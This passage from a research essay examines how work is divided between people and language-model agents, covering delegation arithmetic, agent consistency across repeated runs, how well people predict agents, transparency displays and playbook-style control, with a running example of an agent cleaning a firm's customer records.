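In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) welcomed the board's report and added their own objections. One is that the levels have no consistent order, because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and high on self-directedness (freedom from outside control). An example would be an agent that guesses which customers have moved and emails all of them without asking. They also reject the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Handing over a task creates new work,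 such as setting goals for the machine and monitoring its progress.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, had gone further and rejected the "who does what" question itself. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills, so comparing their existing strengths with those of machines misses automation's main effects. They propose asking instead how people and machines can work well together.

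Bainbridge observed that skills deteriorate when they are not used. If the manager is good at spotting false matches and the firm therefore has them only review merges, they may gradually lose that skill.

Kaber and Endsley defend levels of automation. According to the National Academies' summary of their case, the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers relate the amount of automation to workload, awareness and performance. Designers also have to decide how much to automate whether or not they use a scale. Kaber and Endsley reject the criticism that levels fix the allocation of functions, replying that levels can and do change during the work.

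That reply is correct, and it refutes the claim that levels of automation must be static. A scale describes how a task is divided between people and machines at a given moment, and that division can change. But the reply doesn't address Dekker and Woods's objection, because moving a task back and forth can change the work and people's skills just as a permanent transfer can.

### Changing the division during the work

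Researchers call automation adaptive if the system changes the level of automation, and adaptable if the person does. An adaptive system may make the change at a set time or in response to a critical event, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological sign such as heart rate. For example, the US Air Force's ground-collision system takes control of a fighter when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Cruise control is adaptable because the driver switches it on and off.

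With adaptable automation, people choose when to hand over work, so they can prepare for the change, but they may be too busy to make it when they most need help. An adaptive system makes that choice for them, but may surprise them. A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the National Academies cite, reported that adaptable automation generally did better than adaptive automation on workload, task performance and users' preferences, although there were few studies to compare. Other experiments found that temporarily returning some of the work to people kept them engaged and preserved their skills.

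A language-model agent can also redistribute work in a way that neither term quite covers. If an agent moves from merging records to writing to customers, the machine has changed the division of work, as in adaptive automation. But nobody chose the trigger for that change, whereas the designers of an adaptive system choose its trigger and can tell the user what it is.

Other researchers stopped treating allocation as a comparison of abilities. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, set out five requirements for any division of work:

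- Each member can do every function assigned to it.
- Each can do its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions.
- The coordination that the division creates is reasonable.
- The division suits the way the work changes over time.
- It results from a deliberate decision, preferably early in the design.

The second requirement is easy to overlook in an office. Reading a suggested merge, looking up an unpaid bill and approving an email are each simple, but the manager may have to do all three within ten minutes while on the phone with a customer. Feigh and Pritchett trace such overload partly to "leftover" allocation, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave people an incoherent set of chores. They also warn that a division that keeps changing makes work less predictable.

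Roth, Sushereba and Militello proposed in 2019 that designers compare several allocations before choosing one. Designers would analyse the demands of the work, explore different ways to distribute it, and examine how people and machines would depend on one another in routine and unexpected conditions. For the customer records, the agent might propose every merge and the manager approve each one. Alternatively, the manager might label 50 pairs, the agent would turn the labels into a rule, and a program would apply it. The first option catches more unusual cases but could take days. The second is fast, but a bad rule would affect the whole database. Ernst and colleagues extended this approach with modelling and simulation, and used it to compare crewing arrangements for the Army's planned reconnaissance aircraft on an attack mission.

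As these methods show, the criticism that allocation is fixed is too broad. It applies to designers who use Fitts's list as a rulebook or give a machine one level for a whole job. It also partly applies to ordinary practice. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* reports that most methods decide mainly by comparing the capabilities of people and machines, and almost always consider them as individuals. But the criticism does not apply to adaptive and adaptable automation, the board's framework or the coactive design method. Even the nuclear industry, where jobs are tightly defined, had begun to give up on one-time allocation by 1983, according to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025). The reports it describes treated allocation as a design problem to revisit repeatedly, which is more flexible than Fitts's list but less flexible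 than changing the division during a shift.

### When delegation pays

The flexible methods still need a list of functions that can be reassigned, and an agent may take on unlisted functions during the run. They also need an estimate of how well each party performs each function. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, point out that Fitts's group recognised in 1951 that a proper comparison would require a research programme to produce data on human performance. Engineers could measure an autopilot's performance once and rely on the result for years, but an agent's success rate depends on the model, the wording of the request and the state of the database, and it may change after an update.

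Whether delegation saves time depends on these estimates. Suppose a task takes the manager 60 minutes, and checking the agent's version takes 10. If the check catches every failure and the manager redoes the failed tasks, each delegated task takes 10 minutes, plus another 60 if the agent fails. With an agent that succeeds half the time, that averages 40 minutes per task. Delegation saves time if the agent succeeds on more than one in six tasks, or about 17%.

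Now suppose that a quarter of the failures slip past the check, and that each of these later costs 300 minutes to put right. An average failure then costs 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 300 = 120 minutes. Delegation saves time only if 10 minutes plus 120 times the failure rate comes to less than 60, so the agent must succeed more than 58% of the time. Other assumptions move the threshold further:

| Share of failures the manager misses | Cost of each missed failure | Agent must succeed more than |
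|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17% |
| 25% | 300 minutes | 58% |
| 86% | 300 minutes | 81% |
| 25% | 3,000 minutes | 94% |
| 25% | 60 minutes | 17% |

The 86% in the third row is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers let through. Catching a dangerous command differs from catching a bad merge, but the result suggests that a quarter may be optimistic.

The manager may not know whether the agent's success rate is above the threshold. If the agent succeeds in seven trials out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval), so delegating could save or lose a lot of time. An overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of case. If the agent succeeds on 95% of misspelt names but only 40% of branch offices, and the list has equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 67.5%. That is above the 58% threshold, and delegating everything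 takes 49 minutes per task on average. If the manager handles the branch offices and delegates only the misspelt names, the average falls to 38 minutes. Dividing the work in advance is therefore still worthwhile for a manager who can sort the cases and has tested the agent on each kind.

The calculation also suggests that people may stop checking because it no longer saves them time. If a quarter of failures slip through and each wastes 300 minutes, checking takes more time than it saves once the agent fails less than one task in 18. A manager who stops checking at that point may be making a reasonable choice about their own time. It becomes a bad choice if the rare failure does far more damage than they think, or if somebody else has to deal with the consequences.

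### How people and agents perform together

Experiments on joint performance could supply better estimates, but the largest body of evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, mostly concerns earlier systems. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) cites it for the finding that people with AI outperformed people alone on average. The combinations also did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding AI therefore tended to help people, but it could make an expert's work worse, and adding a person could make the AI's work worse. Most of these experiments had people use AI output to make a decision, so they are better treated as evidence about earlier systems than as a guide to agents.

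Ju and Aral's own study is closer to the manager's situation because nobody divided the work beforehand. In October 2024, they randomly paired 2,234 participants with either another person or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement.

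People paired with an agent made 50% more advertisements each than people paired with another person, or about 5.8 compared with 3.8 when calculated from the totals. Two people working together made about 7.7, so the agent only partly replaced a second person. On a seven-point scale, human raters scored the agent pairs' text 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. The agent pairs' text was also more uniform. Ju and Aral then ran a sample of about 2,000 advertisements on X, where users saw them nearly five million times, and found no significant difference between the two groups in click rate, cost per click or time spent reading the advertised report.

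The division of labour emerged as people worked. Participants paired with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than those paired with a person. They left 58% of the text work to their partner, a share that averages 50% in human pairs by construction. When participants praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise had no clear effect of this kind in human pairs. Ju and Aral think participants were discovering what the agent could do and delegating accordingly.

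This is fairly good evidence that a useful division of labour doesn't have to be decided before the work starts. But a person can judge an advertisement by reading it, and a poor one does little harm, whereas the manager can't tell from a merged record that the merge was wrong. More delegation was associated with better text, but Ju and Aral didn't assign people to delegate more or less, so some people may have delegated more because their agent was already writing well. The experiment also had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so a firm that concluded in 2024 that agents should write and people should choose the pictures would need to test that again.

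Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, offer a framework for improving the performance of human–AI teams. They call a team complementary if it outperforms both people alone and AI alone, and say the evidence that teams achieve this is mixed and depends heavily on context. Their framework lists the strengths and weaknesses of people and AI side by side under reasoning, memory and attention. It resembles Fitts's list but adds a column on how the two should work together. For error detection, for example, AI flags anomalies, people judge them, and the team sets explicit thresholds for deferring to the AI or overriding it.

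That column is an improvement because it describes joint work on the same function. The other two will become outdated, as Fitts's did. They describe AI as overconfident when it fails and people as likely to miss routine errors when tired, and AI's weakness may change much sooner than people's. The framework's rule that people set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions should last longer. Gonzalez and colleagues base this rule on accountability, because AI can't bear responsibility for harm, so it would hold even if the agent became the better judge of customer records.

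### Dividing authority instead of tasks

A firm can build on that rule by allocating authority without assigning the tasks. It would decide in advance how far the agent may act on its own at each stage of the work, and how much that depends on whether anyone can undo the result. The agent might read and analyse any customer record without asking. It could make changes that the manager can reverse, such as merging two records when the originals are kept. For anything irreversible, it would prepare the action and wait for the manager. Within those limits, the manager and the agent could divide the work in any way, and change the division partway through.

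In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should allocate functions and also identify decision points (where an agent has a choice of action) and responsibility points. In the clean-up, the choice between flagging a dormant account and deleting it would be a decision point. The firm could decide who is responsible for that choice before knowing which accounts the agent will find.

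Reversibility matters so much because it changes how much time a mistake wastes. In the last row of the table, an undo function has reduced the time lost to a missed failure to 60 minutes, the same as redoing the task. The threshold falls back to 17%, and it would stay there even if the manager missed every failure. With an irreversible mistake that wastes 3,000 minutes, the threshold is 94%. The firm probably knows whether it keeps backups, even if it has only a vague idea of the agent's success rate.

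The arrangement also takes less of people's attention. If the agent requests approval only before it deletes a record or contacts a customer, the manager might see three requests in an afternoon instead of 50. That should help, although Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through even early in their sessions. The requests would also need to include better information, such as the full list of recipients.

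Reversible actions are harder to identify than they seem. The manager can easily undo a merge on the day it happens. Three weeks later, both branches may have placed orders under the merged account, and restoring the old backup would lose them. An action can also have effects outside the database. If the firm's software automatically emails customers when their details change, undoing the merge doesn't recall the email. Somebody therefore has to classify the actions, which brings back a version of the closed list, but this list is shorter and the firm can treat anything missing from it as irreversible.

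Small changes that are each easy to undo can also be hard to reverse once there are many of them. The agent might make 2,000 minor corrections and leave the manager unable to tell which 30 were wrong. Limiting the number of changes between reviews would help, as would storing each batch separately so that the manager could undo one without losing the others.

The firm still needs some evidence of the agent's ability before it widens the agent's authority. It could let the agent merge records without review after several hundred good merges, but those merges would be weak evidence about whether the agent should write to customers. The old comparison of abilities therefore remains useful when applied to one kind of action at a time. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) takes a similar approach, drawing on work about human-agent collectives, groups in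 which sometimes people lead and sometimes software does.

### What would settle the question

The case for dividing authority rests more on arithmetic and research with older machines than on trials with language-model agents. A trial could give the same office jobs to several groups. One group would follow a division of tasks that experts drew up from the agent's measured success rates. In another, people would divide the work as they went, as Ju and Aral's participants did. A third would have no division of tasks, but the software would hold every irreversible action for approval. The researchers would also need people working alone and agents working alone to tell whether pairing them was worthwhile.

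Half the jobs should contain something the experts hadn't planned for. The researchers should count the time spent on checking and repairs, and look for errors again a month later, when they are harder to undo. They would need about 435 jobs in each group to detect a fall in serious errors from 10% of jobs to 5% (with 80% power at the 5% significance level).

If the experts' division did as well as the others even on the jobs with surprises, fixed allocation would be good enough for much office work, whatever its theoretical faults. If it did well only on the predictable jobs, firms could keep it for those and let people divide the rest as they went. The case for holding irreversible actions would be weakest if the group with the hold made as many serious errors as the group without it, because people would then be approving the mistaken actions that the software had held for their review.

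## Can people predict an agent whose runs differ?

A manager who lets an agent merge duplicate records with misspelt names, but handles branch offices herself, assumes that the agent will keep failing on the same kinds of records. Klein's group and the developers of coactive design made predictability a requirement of teamwork, but a language-model agent may merge two records in one run and leave them separate in the next. Whether a person can learto predict such an agent depends on why its runs differ and which cases it gets wrong.

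### Why the same request produces different results

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates several sources of variation that people often treat as one. The best known is sampling, in which the software draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting value, or seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. If it draws "merge" where it might have drawn "flag", the tool call changes, and so may every later step. The same seed gives the same draws if the model, prompt and numerical conditions also stay the same. On many models, the operator can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token.

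Even then, a model on a shared server may answer the same prompt differently. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests from several customers together in a batch, and that the chips order their additions differently depending on the batch's size. These differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they can change the output when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores.

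Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of this effect to varying server load, which changes batch sizes. Engineers can remove the effect by making each sum come out the same whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software with such a mode, but a sales manager who rents a model from a supplier can't switch it on. The result depends on what other customers request at that moment, so it isn't strictly random. But the manager can't see those requests, so the variation is effectively random for anyone trying to predict the agent.

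Other sources of variation lie outside the model's calculations. A colleague may have edited a record since the last run, or a web page may load more slowly, and fixing the random seed prevents neither. An instruction such as "clean up" has several reasonable readings, and the agent may choose a different one each time. Even a clear instruction usually leaves a choice of strategy. To edit 400 records, the agent could change them one at a time or write a short program to change them all, which is faster but riskier if the program contains a mistake.

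### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are scattered across tasks or concentrated in some of them. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

Researchers use two measures to tell such agents apart. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate for two runs is 28/45, or 62%. Pass@k is a much looser measure, because it counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in k runs.

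Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. An agent that fails every task therefore has perfect consistency and a pass^k of zero.

| | Scattered failures | Concentrated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
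| Pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Tasks on which two runs disagree | 18% | None |
| Success if a person does the least promising tenth by hand | 91% | 100% |
| Success if the majority of three runs decides | 97% | 90% |

Any other agent with a 90% average falls between these two, with a pass^8 from 0.43 to 0.90 and a consistency from 0.64 to 1.

Learning an agent's behaviour case by case helps only when its failures are concentrated in particular cases. When failures are scattered, every case is equally likely to fail, so a person can learn only the overall 90% success rate. But scattered failures are easier to detect, because running the job three times on copies of the database and comparing the results exposes many of them. An agent with concentrated failures makes the same mistake in all three runs, so the comparison makes it look reliable.

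The manager can test which kind of agent they have by running 20 cases twice each. An agent with scattered failures at this rate has about a 98% chance of giving conflicting outcomes on at least one case. No conflicts would suggest that any failures are concentrated. The manager would still have to recognise the tenth of cases that the agent gets wrong before delegating them, which is easy if they are all branch offices and hard if the records have nothing visible in common.

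### How consistent agents have been

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured these properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine information. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent acts as a customer service representative and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used 26 of these 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero except for the reasoning models, which don't offer that setting.

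Outcome consistency was modest for every model, including the newest, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Agents tended to use similar types of action in each run but in a different order. The sales manager could therefore expect searches, comparisons and merges, but wouldn't know whether the agent would look for unpaid bills before or after merging. A different order is harmless in some jobs but matters a great deal when a step is hard to undo.

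Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. That score combines consistency with robustness (how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request) and predictability, which covers the agents' own confidence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. Some of the small models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time, which the measure counts as consistent.

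The consistency measure also gives slightly too high a score with only five runs per task. An agent that succeeded at random half the time on every task should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average. Each benchmark used only one software set-up around the model, and 26 tasks is a small number. The newest model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026, so later models may do better.

Better models could remove much of the problem. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.92, which most managers would accept. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents fall well short of this on realistic tasks and that people keep giving them harder ones. That seems right for now, although it implies that inconsistency is a problem with each agent's hardest tasks rather than a permanent feature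 of language models.

After each task, the researchers also asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then measured the calibration and discrimination of these ratings. Calibration is the match between confidence and success rates, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher ratings to the tasks it got right than to those it got wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and rates every task at 70 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which results to check.

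Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A manager might therefore learn from the agent that about 40 of 400 merges are probably wrong, but not which 40. The agent also gives its ratings after the run, so they may help the manager choose what to check but not what to delegate.

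### What makes repeated runs differ in practice

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines how much different sources of variation matter, using agents tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. A strong agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. On roughly 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs but not all.

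The researchers first removed randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and making the calculations independent of batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. When each model also followed one fixed plan, Qwen returned to about its original rate and the other two gained little more.

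The runs still differed after this treatment. Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of single runs but solved only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs, and the two figures would have been equal if its runs had been identical. The remaining differences probably came from the simulated computer. The researchers think some randomness may help an agent adapt to small changes in that computer, which would explain why removing randomness can backfire.

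They then tested three larger models. The table gives the share of tasks that each one solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
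| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions plus a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clarifying the instructions helped all three models, although Kimi's gain on this measure was small enough to be due to chance. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clear instruction was about as good as several attempts with the original one. Cosmetic changes that did not alter the task had a statistically significant effect only on Claude. Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 but not Claude, and their benefit to Kimi was less clear.

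These gains are probably larger than an office would see. The researchers could see the benchmark's marking scripts when they wrote the clarifications, and the simulated user who explained what was wrong had the same information. The sales manager has no marking script, and may not realise that branch offices need a rule until the agent has merged two of them. Still, the results suggest that some seemingly erratic behaviour comes from the agent guessing differently each time at something the person could have specified. The manager can reduce this guessing without understanding how the model works.

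### Can people tell where a model will succeed?

People also have to form the right expectations. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) builds on Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is. People who trust a machine too much accept its mistakes, and people who trust it too little reject good work. Lee and See thought trust should rest on what the machine's designers made it for (its purpose), how it does the job (its process) and how well it does it (its performance).

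A person's trust can have the same weakness as an agent's confidence rating. Someone who trusts either agent 90% on every record is calibrated on average. But if the agent's failures are concentrated, that person trusts it far too much on a tenth of the records and slightly too little on the rest. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the similar point that a model with a good average can be hard to use productively if people can't work out where it is reliable.

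Several experiments suggest that people find it difficult to predict an agent whose runs differ. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they left the estimate unchanged. A small language model could partly predict the revisions they did make, and they were more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

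Vafa and colleagues also show that a better model can perform worse when people choose which questions to give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well on every question. But someone who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may use it for all their mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong, while the first model's user sensibly sticks to arithmetic.

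The researchers compared eight models with people's expectations. GPT-4 matched those expectations best for users willing to rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who wanted to be 99% sure. This reversal deserves some caution because the scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, the researchers used the small language model's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs, and the models are now old.

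People may expect an agent to behave more regularly than it does. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. They also overestimated AI agents' abilities relative to their own. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who wrote instructions for a chatbot predicted its resulting personality better than chance, but they overestimated its desirable traits and underestimated its tendency to flatter. A manager who writes "be careful with old accounts" may likewise expect more care than the agent takes.

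*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) examined how people respond to an AI tool's failures. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Some participants saw it fail only on the simplest diagrams, and others only on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each diagram it got right.

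Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more, but found no significant difference. They suggest asking separately whether a tool's pattern of success matches what people expected and how clearly people can see that pattern. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do.

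The bids also suggest that people underreact to the failure rates they see. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate it had just shown, and who cared only about average earnings, would have bid about $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants' bids fell by only six cents. The comparison is rough because some participants may have disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write the prompt.

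People can predict behavior well when it follows a simple pattern. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) tested people on algorithms with fixed objectives. When the objective was "available, compact, and aligned", 61% of participants formed a largely or completely correct idea of it, compared with fewer than 1% otherwise. Participants with a more accurate idea predicted better, and few who had the right idea had trouble applying it. But 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of cases correctly with an idea that was mostly or entirely wrong. The manager may therefore not need to know why the agent mishandles branch offices, as long as it does so consistently.

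### What an agent can usefully show

Teaming researchers hoped that better displays would make machines easier to anticipate. Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which applies Endsley's three levels to what an agent discloses. At level 1, the agent shows its current state, goals and intended actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and level 3 adds the results it expects, including its uncertainty and the chance of failure. The clean-up agent might show that it is about to merge two records (level 1), that they share an email address (level 2), and that there is a 5% chance they are different customers (level 3).

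*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a test with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while tracking the robot on a display. Each participant used four versions of the display: level 1 only, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three plus the robot's uncertainty. They understood the robot's reasoning better with all three levels than with two, and predicted its future state better with all three than with one or two. The effect on comprehension was modest, with the display version explaining about 6% of the variation. The extra information didn't increase participants' workload, and showing uncertainty didn't help further.

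Participants also trusted the robot most when they saw all three levels. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed several unmanned vehicles with help from a planning agent, and both performance and trust rose as the agent disclosed more. The two studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) had similar results, except that adding information about uncertainty didn't raise trust any further. But a rise in trust doesn't show that people's trust is better placed, and Chen and colleagues had warned that a transparent display should lower trust in an unreliable agent.

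The squad robot's display showed the factor that weighed most in its choice of action, such as time or supplies, and the robot's designers could read that factor directly from its program. A language-model agent's explanations and written plans have no such direct link to its actions. The agent may write that it archived an account because the customer hadn't ordered since 2021, when it would have archived the account regardless of the last order date.

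Someone with a copy of the database could test that explanation by adding a recent order and checking whether the agent archives the account less often. Because runs vary, the tester would have to run the agent several times with the order and several times without it. If the rate barely changes, the missing orders probably weren't the reason. Few managers would do this for a single record, so they will mostly take explanations on trust or ignore them.

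Judging an explanation by how it reads is a poor substitute for such a test. In the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), only three of the 12 explanations that a model gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so a reader looking for contradictions would have had no warning about the other nine. The confidence ratings that Rabanser and colleagues collected are another form of self-report, and on GAIA they were a weak guide to which answers were wrong. Neither result shows directly whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones, but both suggest that people shouldn't rely heavily on what agents write about themselves.

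People can compare several runs instead of relying on the agent's account of itself. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) showed people several answers to the same question at once. This had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they thought the system was. In interviews, though, participants described checking the answers against each other, and they didn't always take disagreement as a bad sign. That is reasonable for a question of taste, but if three runs disagree about whether two records belong to the same customer, at least one is wrong.

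Some of the three levels therefore survive better than others. The software around the model can supply level 1 accurately by logging each tool call. Level 2 is the weakest because it depends on the agent's account. Level 3 could come from the record of earlier runs instead of from the agent, in a statement such as "In the last 50 merges of this kind, people reversed four." Rabanser and colleagues list as an open question whether measured rates like this would lead to better-calibrated trust than the agent's stated confidence.

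### Predicting limits and failure rates

This suggests a more modest kind of predictability. Instead of trying to anticipate each action, the manager would learn what the agent can't do, how often it fails on each kind of case, and when it will stop and ask. People already plan this way. For example, a shop that knows one parcel in 50 arrives late can promise delivery dates without knowing which parcels will be late.

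For the customer records, the manager could decide which merges to delegate by looking at the limits the database enforces and the failure rate for each kind of case. It wouldn't matter whether the agent searched by email address or telephone number. The manager could rely on the agent's results within limits, which is less than Klein's group asked for but enough to plan the work.

Collecting these figures takes many trials. If the agent makes no mistakes in 30 branch-office cases, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Getting the same assurance for each of ten kinds of case would take 300 trials. The trials should cover many different records, because 30 runs on one pair of branches reveal little about other pairs. A few repeats on the same records are still useful for telling whether failures are scattered across records or concentrated in a few.

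A failure rate also applies only to work similar to the work it was measured on. Rabanser and colleagues explain that engineers normally define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. This requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated conditions, and all three are still vague for language-model agents. The manager is better placed than a benchmark designer, because handling one firm's records is a fairly definite kind of work and the manager can decide what counts as a bad merge. The figures would become doubtful if the firm bought a competitor and inherited its database.

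Rates are a poor guide to rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% has an excellent average, which is why Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall score. Preventing irreversible mistakes therefore still requires enforced limits, and rates are better suited to mistakes that people can find and repair.

How much unpredictability is acceptable also depends on whether someone reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews everything, but unacceptable if it works alone. People who stop reviewing carefully can end up letting the agent work alone without deciding to.

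### Measuring what people learn

A forecasting experiment could show whether people can make this kind of prediction. Researchers would use repeated runs to choose two agents that both succeed on about 90% of office tasks, one with mostly scattered failures and one with mostly concentrated failures. Participants would estimate the chance of success before each run, as they need to when delegating, and again after seeing the output, as they need to when checking it.

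The researchers could grade the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Someone who always said 90% would score 0.09 with either agent. If the failures were perfectly scattered, no forecast made before the run could do better than that on average. If they were perfectly concentrated, someone who learned which cases fail could score 0. The drop below 0.09 would measure how much people had learned about individual cases.

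One group would see only the results of past runs. Others would also see the agent's explanations, its confidence ratings, or a table of measured failure rates for each kind of case. If the table improved forecasts more than the explanations did, designers should focus on keeping records of agents' results. If people's forecasts stayed near 0.09 even with concentrated failures and the table available, busy managers could not reasonably be expected to predict the agent. Good forecasts would not help in practice if people kept delegating the wrong cases. In either situation, a firm would do better to test the agent itself and build the results into the software, so that branch-office cases went straight to a person.

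## Can ordinary language replace agreed procedures?

Sending every branch-office case to a person is a small procedure that somebody has to set up before the agent starts. Older machines needed a procedure for nearly everything they did. A language-model agent will start work from a one-sentence instruction, which saves the manager a lot of preparation but leaves the agent to fill in whatever the instruction omits.

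### From settings to plays

The National Academies classify ways of assigning tasks to a machine by how much detail the person has to provide. Under manual control, the person directs each action. Under programmed control, the person sets the machine's parameters and must reset them when conditions change. A playbook offers preset behaviours that the person can adjust. Under goal-based control, the person provides only a high-level goal.

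Shively and Sadler (2020), in *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, use a drone attack to compare separate tools with a play. An operator using separate tools arms a laser, points it at the target, sends the coordinates to an armed drone, switches drones, arms the missile and fires. If the operator uses a play instead, they select "Prosecute Target" and fire.

Christopher Miller developed the best-known system of this kind, Playbook, with Parasuraman and others. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. The goal of one play, "Airfield Denial", is to put an enemy airfield out of use. The permitted method has a fixed outline in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and they may also suppress air defences before or during the attack.

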